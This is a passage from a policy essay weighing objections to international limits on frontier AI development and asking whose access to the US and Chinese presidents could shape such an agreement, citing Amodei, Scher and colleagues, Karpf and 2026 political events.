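Opponents worry most about losing an advantage. Trump says American companies would give up their lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have this effect. Global Times complains instead that a slowdown would protect American dominance. Both could be right, depending on the agreement. Limits on American companies alone would help China catch up, while a slowdown combined with chip controls could keep China behind. A verified limit on both countries would avoid the worst of each problem, but only if inspectors could detect cheating.

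Restriction would also delay benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die during a decades-long pause of diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised systems for medicine and other safe uses, which would preserve some of those benefits. How many depends on whether the important cures need general AI.

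Another objection is that governments would gain too much power. They would know where every large group of chips was and would monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. The reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is not, people would have accepted decades of surveillance to prevent something that was not imminent. The agreement would also give an authoritarian government a veto over AI research in democracies, which domestic safeguards could not remove.

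Critics also suspect regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that accusation when Amodei argued in June 2026 for giving governments this power. Even a ban on large training runs, which would stop the leading companies from building better models, could protect them from competition. They could keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could lawfully train a rival of the same size. Governments would need to control prices or require companies to share their models to prevent a lasting monopoly.

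Distrusting AI companies is not in itself a reason to oppose regulation. Karpf, who does not trust Amodei to set the pace, calls an unregulated race for customers and investment a recipe for the worst outcomes. He wants someone other than the companies to be in charge.

### Access to the governments that matter

If a restriction needs both the US and China, the people who can reach Trump and Xi matter far more than those who can reach most other leaders. A campaigner who persuades 100 British parliamentarians may change British law, but a single adviser who persuades one of the two presidents could decide whether a global agreement is possible. The people who control access to the presidents therefore gain power too. For outside scientists, an unofficial meeting in Beijing may be worth more than a seat on a UN panel, even though the panel's report goes to every government.

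Access to leaders does not guarantee influence over their decisions. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September and favoured selling American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also favoured the sales, while Bessent was more hawkish, KJZZ reported. By November the administration had tightened its restrictions, even though Huang had access that almost no scientist could match.

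Voter pressure might make this kind of access less important. Trump announced the joint guardrails less than three weeks after midterm elections in which voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Technology outages had also led him to replace the White House cyber director. These events may have made him more willing to talk about limits. But he still promoted data centres in the same press briefing, and told communities to make the companies pay rather than refuse the projects. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has gone much further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but her party does not control the White House.

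America's allies have had less visible effect. The United States opposed the UN's scientific panel despite broad support for it, and has not since softened its opposition to international regulation. China has more to bargain with than the allies because it can offer to restrain the developers Trump most fears. That may be why he announced guardrails after meeting Xi.

Pressure from companies has also had limited results. When the heads of four leading developers called for a slower pace in September, Trump told the industry not to slow down. They may have contributed to his later change of tone, but he did not adopt the limits on speed that Amodei wanted.

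Voters, rivals and companies can therefore put a restriction on a president's agenda without help from experts, but they are much less able to write one that works. For example, a government has to decide whether inspectors should look for clusters of 16 chips or of 1,000. If it chose without technical advice, it could sign a ban that a hidden data centre would break in 12 days.
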